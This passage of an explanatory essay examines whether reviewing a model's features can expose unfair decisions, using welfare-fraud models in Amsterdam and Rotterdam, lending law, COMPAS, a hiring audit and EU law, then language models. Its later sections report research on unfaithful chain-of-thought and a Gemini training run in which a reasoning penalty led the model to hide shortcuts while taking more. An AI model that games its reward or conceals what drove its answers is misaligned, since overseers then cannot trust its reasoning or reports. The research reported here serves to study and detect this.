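The model was an explainable boosting machine, an additive model of the same family as the one that revealed the asthma rule. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and it flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56.

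Before trying the plan on real applicants, the city got approval from its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other outsiders, did not approve. Its members first heard about the model in autumn 2021, and their criticism led the city to use fewer features and to drop age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the experiment. It wrote that using the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

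The council objected to scoring applicants at all, so no change to the list of features could have resolved its objection. The City of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* credit the council with "valuable input" on the design and use of the model, but do not mention that it wanted the project to end.

### Four ways to count the same errors

The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, although none of its 15 features recorded nationality.

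Amsterdam's welfare fraud model looked more or less unfair depending on the measure of fairness used. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
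| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were worse off on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants were worse off on the last because flags against them were more often mistaken. The city chose the second measure, reasoning that an investigation harms people who have done nothing wrong, so every group should bear an equal share of that burden.

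Equalizing one measure can widen the gap on another. Suppose the city had brought the second row to 14% for both groups without losing any correct flags. About 40% of flags against Dutch applicants would then have been wrong, compared with 28% of those against non-Dutch applicants. The gap in the last row would have doubled from 6 points to 12.

The city corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to cases in which a Western applicant had needed investigation or a non-Western applicant had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. After retraining, Western and non-Western applicants were about equally likely to be wrongly flagged. As in the invented example, the gap in the last row grew substantially. Full-time parents, whom the first version had already wrongly flagged more often than other people, also did worse than before. The city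 had not tested for bias against parents.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials in a letter that a model corrected for bias against migrants in general could still treat migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, unfairly. He argued that such biases would be hard to detect.

### The pilot

Amsterdam then used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, the city promised that the model would treat groups more equally than the existing process "on almost all sensitive characteristics" and lead to fewer unnecessary investigations. It also said that one employee would confirm that a flagged application needed investigating, another would investigate, and a third would decide.

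In the pilot, the number of investigations mostly went up, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. The bias had also reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The city official in charge of social affairs ended the project in November 2023. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still describes its advantages in the present tense.

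The extra investigations probably resulted from the training data. More than half of the past cases in it had been labelled as worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data tends to score ordinary applicants too high. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have solved this, but the journalists found the reversed bias harder to explain.

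Some of it may have been chance, because the pilot was small. Suppose, for illustration, that the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women. Women would be wrongly flagged 22% more often, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance even if the model treated both groups alike. A city would therefore want more than a few months of data before deciding that a bias has gone or come back. The project manager asked for about another year of testing.

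The accounts also differ on whether anyone could compare the model with caseworkers during the pilot. According to the joint investigation, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. In Lighthouse Reports' technical account, the model replaced the caseworkers entirely, so the city had nothing from the same period to compare it with.

Amsterdam did nearly everything that defenders of feature review recommend. The model was readable, it used few features, and people who would be subject to it had a say in choosing them. Yet outcome tests, rather than feature review, exposed both the bias against migrants and the reversed bias in the pilot. Because the model was readable, the journalists could work out how it would score an imaginary applicant. But privacy law prevented the city from sharing real applicants' data, so the journalists had to ask the city to run the tests on that data,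 and it could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

The city went back to relying on its caseworkers. It had earlier tested their decisions for comparison and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping the model also meant choosing to return to a biased process.

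### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

Rotterdam's model was far harder to review. From 2017 to 2021 it ranked the city's about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules, and the city investigated an average of about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year. The model combined 500 decision trees and had 315 inputs, among them age, sex, days lived at the current address, roughly twenty facts about language, and caseworkers' impressions of people, including comments on their appearance.

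According to a written answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, Rotterdam said it had looked critically at whether each variable was useful and non-discriminatory. The city told the journalists that it had changed the selection of variables four times, then suspended the model in 2021 after finding bias it could not remove. It also had a script that could test whether groups such as women or young people were over-represented among those flagged, but confirmed that it had never used the script.

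The journalists tested features by making two copies of the training data that differed in one fact for everybody and comparing the scores. The model flagged about 2.2 times as many people when everyone's Dutch was set to poor as when it was set to good. When they made everybody a migrant mother in one copy and a single Dutch man in the other, the model was more than five times as likely to flag the migrant mothers.

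This method shows how the model uses a feature, but Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that some of the altered profiles will be improbable, such as a person over 60 with a young child. The city also withheld the results of past investigations, so the journalists could not work out whether the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others.

A feature's name may tell a reviewer little about what the model uses. The model could not process the text of caseworkers' comments and recorded only whether there was one. People with poor Dutch were less likely to have a comment in fields such as "attitude", and for the journalists' imaginary migrant worker the missing comment slightly raised the score. A reviewer might object to judging people on their attitude, or defend it, without guessing that the model was penalizing people for a missing comment.

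### A committee's verdict on 17 features

In 2023 the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit asked a committee of five people to review the features of the Rotterdam model. The members were two academics, an alderman from another city, the Amsterdam ombudsman and a researcher from Rotterdam's ombudsman. Their non-binding advice, published in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), accepts 6 of 17 features for choosing which welfare recipients to re-examine and rejects 11. The table gives some of the verdicts with the committee's reasoning.

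| Feature | Verdict | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Missing an appointment with the city | Accept | Suggests the person is not cooperating, which bears on the check |
| Age | Accept | Nobody can choose it, but there can be good reason to distinguish by it |
| Postcode | Reject | Proxy for origin |
| Low literacy | Reject | Proxy for origin, though it may indicate a risk of mistakes |
| Assertiveness | Reject | Subjective, even with a protocol for scoring it |
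| Line of work | Reject | The job market changes, so last year's pattern may not hold |

The committee's verdicts depended on the purpose of the check. It assumed that the city would be suspicious of the people it selected. If the city used the model to offer help with paperwork, the committee would be more willing to accept features such as low literacy. Caruana similarly argues that the pneumonia model is acceptable for an insurer but dangerous in a hospital.

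The committee and Amsterdam both considered age carefully and came to opposite conclusions, and each can give a reason. Age influenced the Rotterdam model's scores more than any other feature, but its training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. So even a reviewer who accepts the use of age in principle should reject what this model had learned about young people. The committee knew that the data were unrepresentative, but it advised only on questions that existing guidance did not answer, and data quality was not one of them.

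The committee also rejected the type of model. The city could explain a selection only by reporting how many of the decision trees had picked the person because of age and how many because of living situation, which would mean nothing to most recipients. The committee wanted letters that say something like "your age is between A and B and you live with a partner". A recipient could check whether this is true and object to the category, but would not learn why people of that age who live with a partner deserve a closer look.

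The committee wanted the city to keep checking some recipients at random alongside any profile it used. If investigators visit only the people a model selects, they never find out about errors among everybody else, and the next model is trained on the same skewed records. Random checks in Rotterdam had found irregularities, deliberate or not, in about 21% of cases, compared with about half of the cases in the training data.

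### What a US refusal notice contains

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a lender must give a refused applicant the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Writing that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

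The commentary allows several ways to choose the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each feature with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The table shows this comparison for the car-loan applicant from the scorecard example, using invented averages.

| Feature | Her points | Average, people who just passed | Average, all applicants |
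|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80 | 90 | 120 |
| Late payments | −30 | −45 | −15 |
| Months at address | 6 | 15 | 40 |

Compared with people who just passed, she lost 10 points on income and 9 on her address, and did better than average on late payments. Compared with all applicants, she lost 40 points on income, 34 on her address and 15 on late payments. Her late payment is therefore a reason for the refusal only under the second comparison, although both describe the scorecard accurately. With a neural network, the lender would also have to choose a post-hoc method to assign the points, and those methods often disagree.

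The notice might then read "income; length of residence". According to the commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant and can, for example, write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The credit-scoring system from around 1980 could have lowered an applicant's score because she had not moved recently enough, and she would have received the same notice. She might then wrongly assume that she had moved too recently.

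The applicant can use the notice to catch a mistake, such as a wrongly recorded income, but not to work out the pass mark, how many points each feature carries or how the lender treats other people. Under the commentary, the lender must give the actual reasons, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant may not see what they have to do with credit. The rule therefore requires a faithful description of the reasons but not a justification for them. Only someone with access to the lender's model can confirm that the description is faithful. That check matters because there is often a respectable reason available for either decision, as Zhou and Joachims found with the COMPAS records.

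Regulators have also encouraged lenders to check for themselves whether their models decide on reasonable grounds. *Keeping Fintech Fair* (2017), by Carol Evans of the Federal Reserve, advised lenders considering new kinds of data to ask first how the data relate to creditworthiness. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator had issued guidance on model risk, which suggested that experts could check the intuition behind a model's results and confirm that they make sense. Both documents call for a kind of feature review, but neither gives a refused applicant a right to see the result. Both also rely on the kind of intuitive judgement that Selbst and Barocas distrust. A written record of the evidence for each link, similar to the documentation Selbst and Barocas propose, would give an examiner something more concrete to check.

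### The impact standard in late 2026

The CFPB's rule of April 2026 kept the duty to give reasons but removed the effects test, which had been in Regulation B since 1977. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* links the removal to an executive order of April 2025 that directed federal agencies to stop using disparate impact. The CFPB had changed its practice before the rule took effect. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), it told Congress in the spring that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August.

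Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington, D.C., in May. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, so it is in force, and the written arguments will run until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog. According to the blog, the case is likely to reach the Supreme Court, and the justices may well decide that ECOA does not cover disparate impact. The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to an announcement from one of the legal organizations representing them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

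Until a court rules otherwise, whether an applicant can bring a claim based on unequal impact depends on the type of loan and the state. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explained in May that mortgage lenders could still face these disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and that the rule left state laws alone. The Fair Housing Act doesn't cover credit cards, personal loans and most car loans. A young applicant for one of these who loses points for having moved recently would therefore have to bring the claim under state law.

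This makes reviewing features more important. A lender with an approval ratio of 0.75 on car loans now has less reason to fear a federal regulator, provided that nobody chose the features to exclude a group. Regulators looking for direct evidence of intent will presumably look at which features a lender uses and why it chose them. But reviewing features is a poor way to detect the kind of rule the effects test was meant to catch, one that looks neutral but has a severe effect.

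### Reconstructing COMPAS from outside

Courts have used COMPAS scores while the formula behind them remained a trade secret. Researchers could therefore study COMPAS only through data that ProPublica obtained from Broward County. These data contain defendants' scores and parts of their criminal records, but not their answers to the full questionnaire.

In *Distill-and-Compare* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues trained one additive model to imitate the COMPAS scores and a second to predict who actually reoffended, using the same features for both. If the two models' curves for a feature differ, COMPAS may be giving that feature more or less weight than the outcomes support. The comparison depends on having the right features, so the researchers also devised a statistical test for missing ones, which indicated that the data probably lacked at least one important feature that COMPAS uses.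 The curves in the first model may therefore partly reflect information that nobody outside the company that makes COMPAS can see.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to recover part of the COMPAS formula. They found that the scores did not seem to fall in a straight line with age, although the company's description implied that they did. After they subtracted a curved effect of age, the scores no longer needed to depend on race except through age and criminal history. ProPublica had concluded otherwise, using a different assumption about age.

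The researchers showed that a formula without race could account for the COMPAS scores, but without the questionnaire answers they could not show that COMPAS uses that formula. They also found people with long criminal records and low scores, which could come from typing errors, missing records or the formula itself. A defendant with a short record and a high score would be no better able to identify the cause. Two skilled teams worked for years on questions that the company could have settled quickly by publishing the formula.

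### Auditing a hiring tool

The hiring company pymetrics let auditors examine its system. Applicants played computer games that measured traits such as attention and willingness to take risks, and a model compared their results with those of an employer's existing staff. The company tested each model on people whose sex and ethnicity it knew, and released it only if it met the four-fifths rule.

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) describe the audit of Pymetrics in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. The auditors, from Northeastern University, could inspect the company's code. They found that the test for adverse impact worked as the company claimed, that the models did not use protected characteristics directly, and that staff could not easily bypass the safeguards. Pymetrics paid for the audit, and some of its employees co-authored the paper.

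The auditors checked the company's outcome test. They did not set out to establish whether appetite for risk in a game is a good reason to hire somebody, or whether the games predict job performance. An applicant rejected because of the games could learn from the audit that the model had probably passed the four-fifths rule when pymetrics released it, but not that the employer had judged them on something relevant. The Amsterdam pilot also gives reason for caution about tests before release, since a model that had passed one there failed on new applicants.

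### What European law lets people ask

European law gives individuals a more direct claim to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check, and an Austrian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what that phrase means. The Court ruled on 27 February 2025.

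The Court held that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It could be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If the company invokes trade secrets, it must give the protected information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see.

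For the car-loan applicant, this would improve on "length of residence", because she could learn that four more months at her address would have got her the loan. The explanation must describe what the company really did, so she could also complain if it were false, and a court could examine the protected details to check. But the Court asked for an account of the logic, not for a reason why months at an address should count. A lender could also still choose to mention whichever change suited it.

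The right applies to decisions made solely by automated means. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held in 2023 that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A city that has three employees check each flagged application, as Amsterdam planned, could argue that its decisions are not solely automated.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would close part of this gap. It lets people ask an organization for a clear explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly harms them, even if a person took the final decision. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes many of those used for welfare, credit and hiring. The 2024 Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed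 postponing the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for those on this list. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules but depends on them to define which systems are high-risk, so people may not be able to rely on it before those rules take effect.

Under Article 86, an applicant in Amsterdam could have asked why the city was investigating her and learned that Smart Check had flagged her application, perhaps because of the number of addresses on her file. If that number was wrong, she could have corrected it. But she would not have learned that the model wrongly flagged women more often than men. The city discovered this only by comparing the results for everyone in the pilot.

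## Language models and features without names

A lender can also give the whole loan file to a language model and ask for a decision. The file might contain a cover letter, payslips and a branch manager's notes, and any phrase in it could affect the answer. Employers can do the same with CVs. There is no list of such a model's features to sort into green, yellow and red. A reviewer can read the reasons the model writes, or use existing research methods to look for features inside the model.

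### Testing written reasons

Many language models write out a *chain of thought*, a step-by-step argument, before they answer. For a loan, the argument might be that the applicant's debts are high for her income, so the lender should refuse. A chain of thought may not be faithful to how the model decided, even though it looks like the account a feature review needs. Researchers test this by changing one detail of the input. If the answer changes too, the detail mattered, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

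Turpin and colleagues ran early tests of this kind in 2023, using cues such as an answer recommended by a supposed expert. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had changed the answer, it appeared in the reasoning only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning also tended to be longer when it left the hint out, so the length of an explanation doesn't show that it is complete.

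Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 models that anyone can download. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Training method predicted this rate better than model size did. Small differences between models mean little, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A refused applicant would probably see only the model's final answer. Using a simple keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. A lender that keeps the full reasoning therefore has much better evidence than the applicant, but it is still incomplete.

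Hints in exam questions are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. One sign of it is that a model answers "yes" both when asked whether A is larger than B and when asked whether B is larger than A, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

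### One sentence in a loan file

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, applied the idea to decisions about people. They tested seven models, all from 2025, on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The loan and university files were synthetic. The test has four steps:

1. A language model reads 30 of the files and suggests details that might affect a decision, such as religion or writing style. It does not see any decisions.
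2. For each detail, a language model writes two versions of a file, one that emphasizes the detail and one that removes or reverses it.
3. The model under test decides both versions and gives its reasoning.
4. The researchers count how often the decision flips in each direction. If the detail made no difference, flips should be about equally common both ways.

They report a detail as an unstated bias if the imbalance is statistically significant and the reasoning cites the detail in at most 30% of the flipped cases.

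Two versions of a loan file differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one, calling the ratio of debt to income an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion. A single flip could be chance, but over 2,500 files the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 93 more approvals. It mentioned religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of responses where the decision flipped.

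The table gives some of the other unstated biases, in percentage points.

| Decision | Detail | Model | Effect on acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Better English | Gemma 3 27B | +4.8 |
| Loan | More formal tone | Gemma 3 27B | +4.4 |
| Job interview | Woman instead of man | Gemma 3 27B | +5.0 |
| Job interview | Ability to speak Spanish | QwQ-32B | +4.0 |
| University place | White-sounding name | Gemma 3 12B | −5.8 |

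All the unstated gender biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found favoured women, and all the unstated racial and ethnic biases favoured minorities. Bertrand and Mullainathan had found the opposite racial pattern among human employers. A reviewer who looks only for bias against women or minorities would miss the biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found.

The test gives a reviewer something like a feature list, with the direction and size of each effect, for a model that has no such list. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or penalize certain applicants, the test caught 34 of 40 such biases. But it checks only details that a language model suggests, and the researchers had to drop 42% of those because the rewritten files differed in other ways too.

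A detail left off the list may still have affected the decision, because Arcuschin and colleagues set aside any detail that the reasoning regularly discusses, even if only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, often mentioned applicants' backgrounds and in loan cases called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If an applicant's background did change the decision, such a statement misleads a reviewer more than silence would. The test also counts a bias as unstated when the reasoning conveys it through a proxy, such as an activity more common in one group.

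### A penalty on written reasoning

A lender that finds objectionable reasons in a model's chain of thought might want to train the model not to write them. Google did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) also reached the model's written reasoning.

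Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of the model's shortcuts that were missing from its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

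This was one small run, and no Google product uses the model. The run didn't involve loans, but the lesson probably applies to them. If a lender penalized a model whenever it mentioned an applicant's religion, the model could end up giving acceptable reasons for the same decisions.

Written reasoning is better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the task is too hard to do without it. A model that needs to write out intermediate steps has to include the relevant information in the text. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, from Google DeepMind's safety researchers, points out that people still may not be able to understand that information, although models tend to reason in ordinary language. A model can judge a CV without writing anything, so its chain of thought may give respectable reasons for a decision based on something else.

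Future models may also do more of their work outside the text they write. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reposts a news report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps. If the report is right, a reviewer who reads only the text would see less of what led to a decision.

### How researchers find internal features

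Inside a language model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A single number in the list usually responds to many unrelated things, so a reviewer can't treat it as a feature. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a sum of patterns:

activations = f₁ × v₁ + f₂ × v₂ + f₃ × v₃ + … + constant + error

Each v is a fixed pattern, and its f measures how strongly the pattern is present in this piece of text. The patterns are the candidate internal features. Researchers find and name them as follows:

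1. They run a large amount of ordinary text through the language model and record its activations.
2. They train the autoencoder to keep the error small while also keeping the f values small. The second requirement pushes most of them to zero, so only a few patterns describe any one piece of text.
3. For each pattern, they collect the passages in which its f is largest.
4. They switch the pattern off and see which words the language model becomes more or less likely to produce.
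5. A person looks at both kinds of evidence and writes a label, such as "words about nursing".

The autoencoder does not produce the labels, so a feature's name is a person's hypothesis about what it does.

### A feature review of professors and nurses

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used these features to test feature review directly in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their professional biographies. The training biographies were only of male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could succeed by learning about the professions, gender, or both.

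Every man in the biographies was a professor and every woman a nurse, so anyone who used gender alone would be right every time. Neither accuracy on similar biographies nor the within-group check could have exposed the problem. To recognize it, someone had to know that a person's pronouns do not determine their profession.

The researchers first estimated how much switching off each internal feature would change the classifier's performance. They found 67 that mattered, examined each by hand, and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including some that made words associated with women more likely in women's biographies. Then they switched those 55 off.

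To measure the effect, they used a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. On this set, a classifier that ignores gender should match a person's gender about 50% of the time. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
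| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The reviewers used no balanced data, and the retraining used the original one-sided biographies. The resulting classifier was still about as accurate as one trained on balanced data.

Marks and colleagues also tried choosing features by calculation rather than human judgement. They used the balanced biographies to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, and switched those off. The classifier again got 88.5% of professions right, but only 62.9% in the worst group, compared with 76.0% after human review. They also tried reviewing individual numbers in the activations instead of the autoencoder's features, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

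This is some of the best evidence that reviewing features can work. The reviewers removed a bias that could not be detected from the training data, and the classifier became both fairer and more accurate. But the reviewers were the researchers who had designed the problem, and they knew that the bias involved gender. The experiment doesn't show how often an auditor without that knowledge would make the same judgements, or whether two auditors would agree.

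Relevance was also unusually easy to judge in this task, because hardly anyone would defend using "she" to identify a nurse. In a loan decision, reviewers would have to decide whether features such as "career breaks" or "informal writing" are relevant, and the surveys about bail suggest that they would disagree about many of them.

### Hiring bias and an edit inside the model

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested language models on real CVs, changing only the signs of a candidate's race or gender. They told every model not to discriminate. In a simple test, these instructions worked, and the four downloadable models had racial gaps of less than two percentage points. They then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.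 With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of black candidates.

Given the same details, three leading commercial models of the time showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". The gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, but came back when the researchers added an instruction to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured black over white candidates and women over men, even after the researchers removed all language about diversity from Meta's description.

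Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. The model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender in any of these cases. For other models, they searched the explanations for keywords and had a language model read them, and again found no mention. A reviewer who read only the explanations would have seen no sign that race or gender affected the decisions.

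The researchers then changed the models' activations directly. They did not use a sparse autoencoder. Instead, they averaged the activations for texts about white people and for texts about black people and took the difference between the averages as a direction for race. They then moved every CV's activations to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

new activations = old activations − (p − m) × u

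Here u is the direction, p is the CV's position along it, and m is the midpoint. Suppose the average position is 3 for one group and 7 for the other, so the midpoint is 5. CVs at 2 and 6.5 both move to 5, and the model can no longer tell them apart by their position along that direction. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender, at every layer of the network.

With this edit, the gaps usually fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5. The edit also lowered the four models' scores on a general knowledge test, by 0.1, 0.5, 1.1 and 3.7 points. Average acceptance rates in the settings without bias changed by at most 1.8 points.

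In another test, the CVs gave no name but listed membership in a college's alumni network, which can be a proxy for race. The models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The edit greatly reduced this gap, even though the researchers had found the race direction using a separate set of invented texts that signalled race in other ways. This is good evidence that the models were using the colleges partly to infer race, although colleges can also signal prestige or region. Participants in Goyal's lending experiment, who saw only that certain colleges lowered a score, had trouble recognising the colleges as a proxy.

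Unlike a feature review, the edit targeted only race and gender, which the researchers chose in advance, so it would not have revealed a preference for formal writing. It also requires access to the model's activations, which an employer that rents a commercial model over the internet usually doesn't have. The experiment covered only two racial groups and two genders, and it did not include detailed job descriptions.

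### Misleading labels and unread features

A label can be wrong even if it fits every passage a reviewer read. Suppose an internal feature is strongest in passages about steady employment, so a reviewer labels it "steady employment". The feature might also respond weakly to men's names, but passages showing this would not be among the strongest examples. The reviewer would then approve a feature that gives men a small advantage. A reviewer could catch this by switching the feature off while the model processes files for men and women that are otherwise identical, and checking whether the gap between their results changes.

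In Marks and colleagues' study, crowdworkers rated the autoencoder's features as much easier to interpret than individual numbers in the activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, cites ratings of this kind as a foundation for further work. But people can misinterpret a feature that they find easy to interpret, just as they found it easy to explain either version of the story about wolves and snow.

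Some features mix meanings that a reviewer would want to separate. A feature might respond both to words about caring for patients and to women's names, because the two often occur together in the training text. Removing it would reduce gender bias but also discard useful information about nursing. Some of the 55 features removed from the classifier of professors and nurses may have been mixed in this way, since its accuracy rose from 88.5% to 93.1% when it could readjust to their loss. The gain could also have come from better use of the 12 remaining features.

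Conversely, a single concept can be spread over many features. Most of the 55 features presumably had to do with gender, so a reviewer who found the most obvious one and stopped there would have left most of the bias in place.

The autoencoder also fails to capture part of the model's activations. In Pythia-70M, this error accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, and nobody can label it. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) maps the professions classifier again with autoencoders specialized for rare concepts, and its map still includes error terms that affect the output. A fact about only a few applicants, such as membership of a small religious group, could easily be in the unlabeled part.

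The number of features is another obstacle. Pythia-70M represents text with 512 numbers at each of the 18 places Marks and colleagues studied. Their autoencoders have 64 features for each of those numbers, or about 590,000 candidates in total, and the model is thousands of times smaller than today's largest. The researchers could review the professions classifier because only 67 features mattered much for it. When they studied how the same model makes verbs agree with their subjects, they raised the threshold for inclusion so that there would be fewer parts to label. The remaining 86 parts accounted for only about 21% of the model's performance, so a reviewer who understood all of them would still not know how the model does most of the task.

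Marks and colleagues built an automatic system that found thousands of behaviours in Pythia-70M and the features involved in each, but left most of those features unlabelled. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* supports such systems because they do not need constant human supervision. This independence is useful for finding features, but someone still has to decide whether a lender should use those features.

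### Judging a preference for formal writing

Gemma 3 27B preferred loan applications written in a formal tone, but its reasoning mostly did not cite the tone. Its written reasons therefore do not meet the first requirement, that an explanation be true of the model.

Paired files give better evidence, because they show that the tone changed some decisions. Researchers could go further by finding a direction for formality in the activations, moving every application to the midpoint along it, and checking whether the gap disappears. This would be stronger evidence than a label, because it tests how the feature affects the decision.

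Neither method shows that formal writers are better borrowers. Selbst and Barocas worried about models that rely on a correlation nobody can explain, but here the lender may not have a correlation at all. The scorecard's weights come from records of who repaid and who didn't. A general-purpose language model is trained mainly on other text, and its tendency to favor formal prose may have nothing to do with whether this lender's customers repay. The files in Arcuschin and colleagues' test were synthetic, so they can't show whether formal writers are better borrowers either.

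The lender would have to compare tone with repayment in its own records, among applicants with similar incomes and debts. It would also need to make the comparison within groups, because people who learned English as adults may write less formally, and the model could then be penalizing them for their national origin. Even if formal writers did repay slightly more often, many people would object to refusing someone a loan over their prose style, and no method for reading the model can settle whether they are right.

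The explanation also has to cover the outcome and the cut-off, and a language model's instructions often contain much of that information. Karvonen and Marks made a racial gap reappear by adding a request for the top 10% of candidates to the instructions. The lender should therefore document the exact wording of its instructions and rerun its tests whenever that wording changes, even if the model stays the same.

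A lender could avoid much of this by using the language model only to copy facts such as income and late payments into a table and letting the scorecard decide. Reviewers would have a list of features again, though someone would still have to check that the model copies the facts equally accurately for every group.
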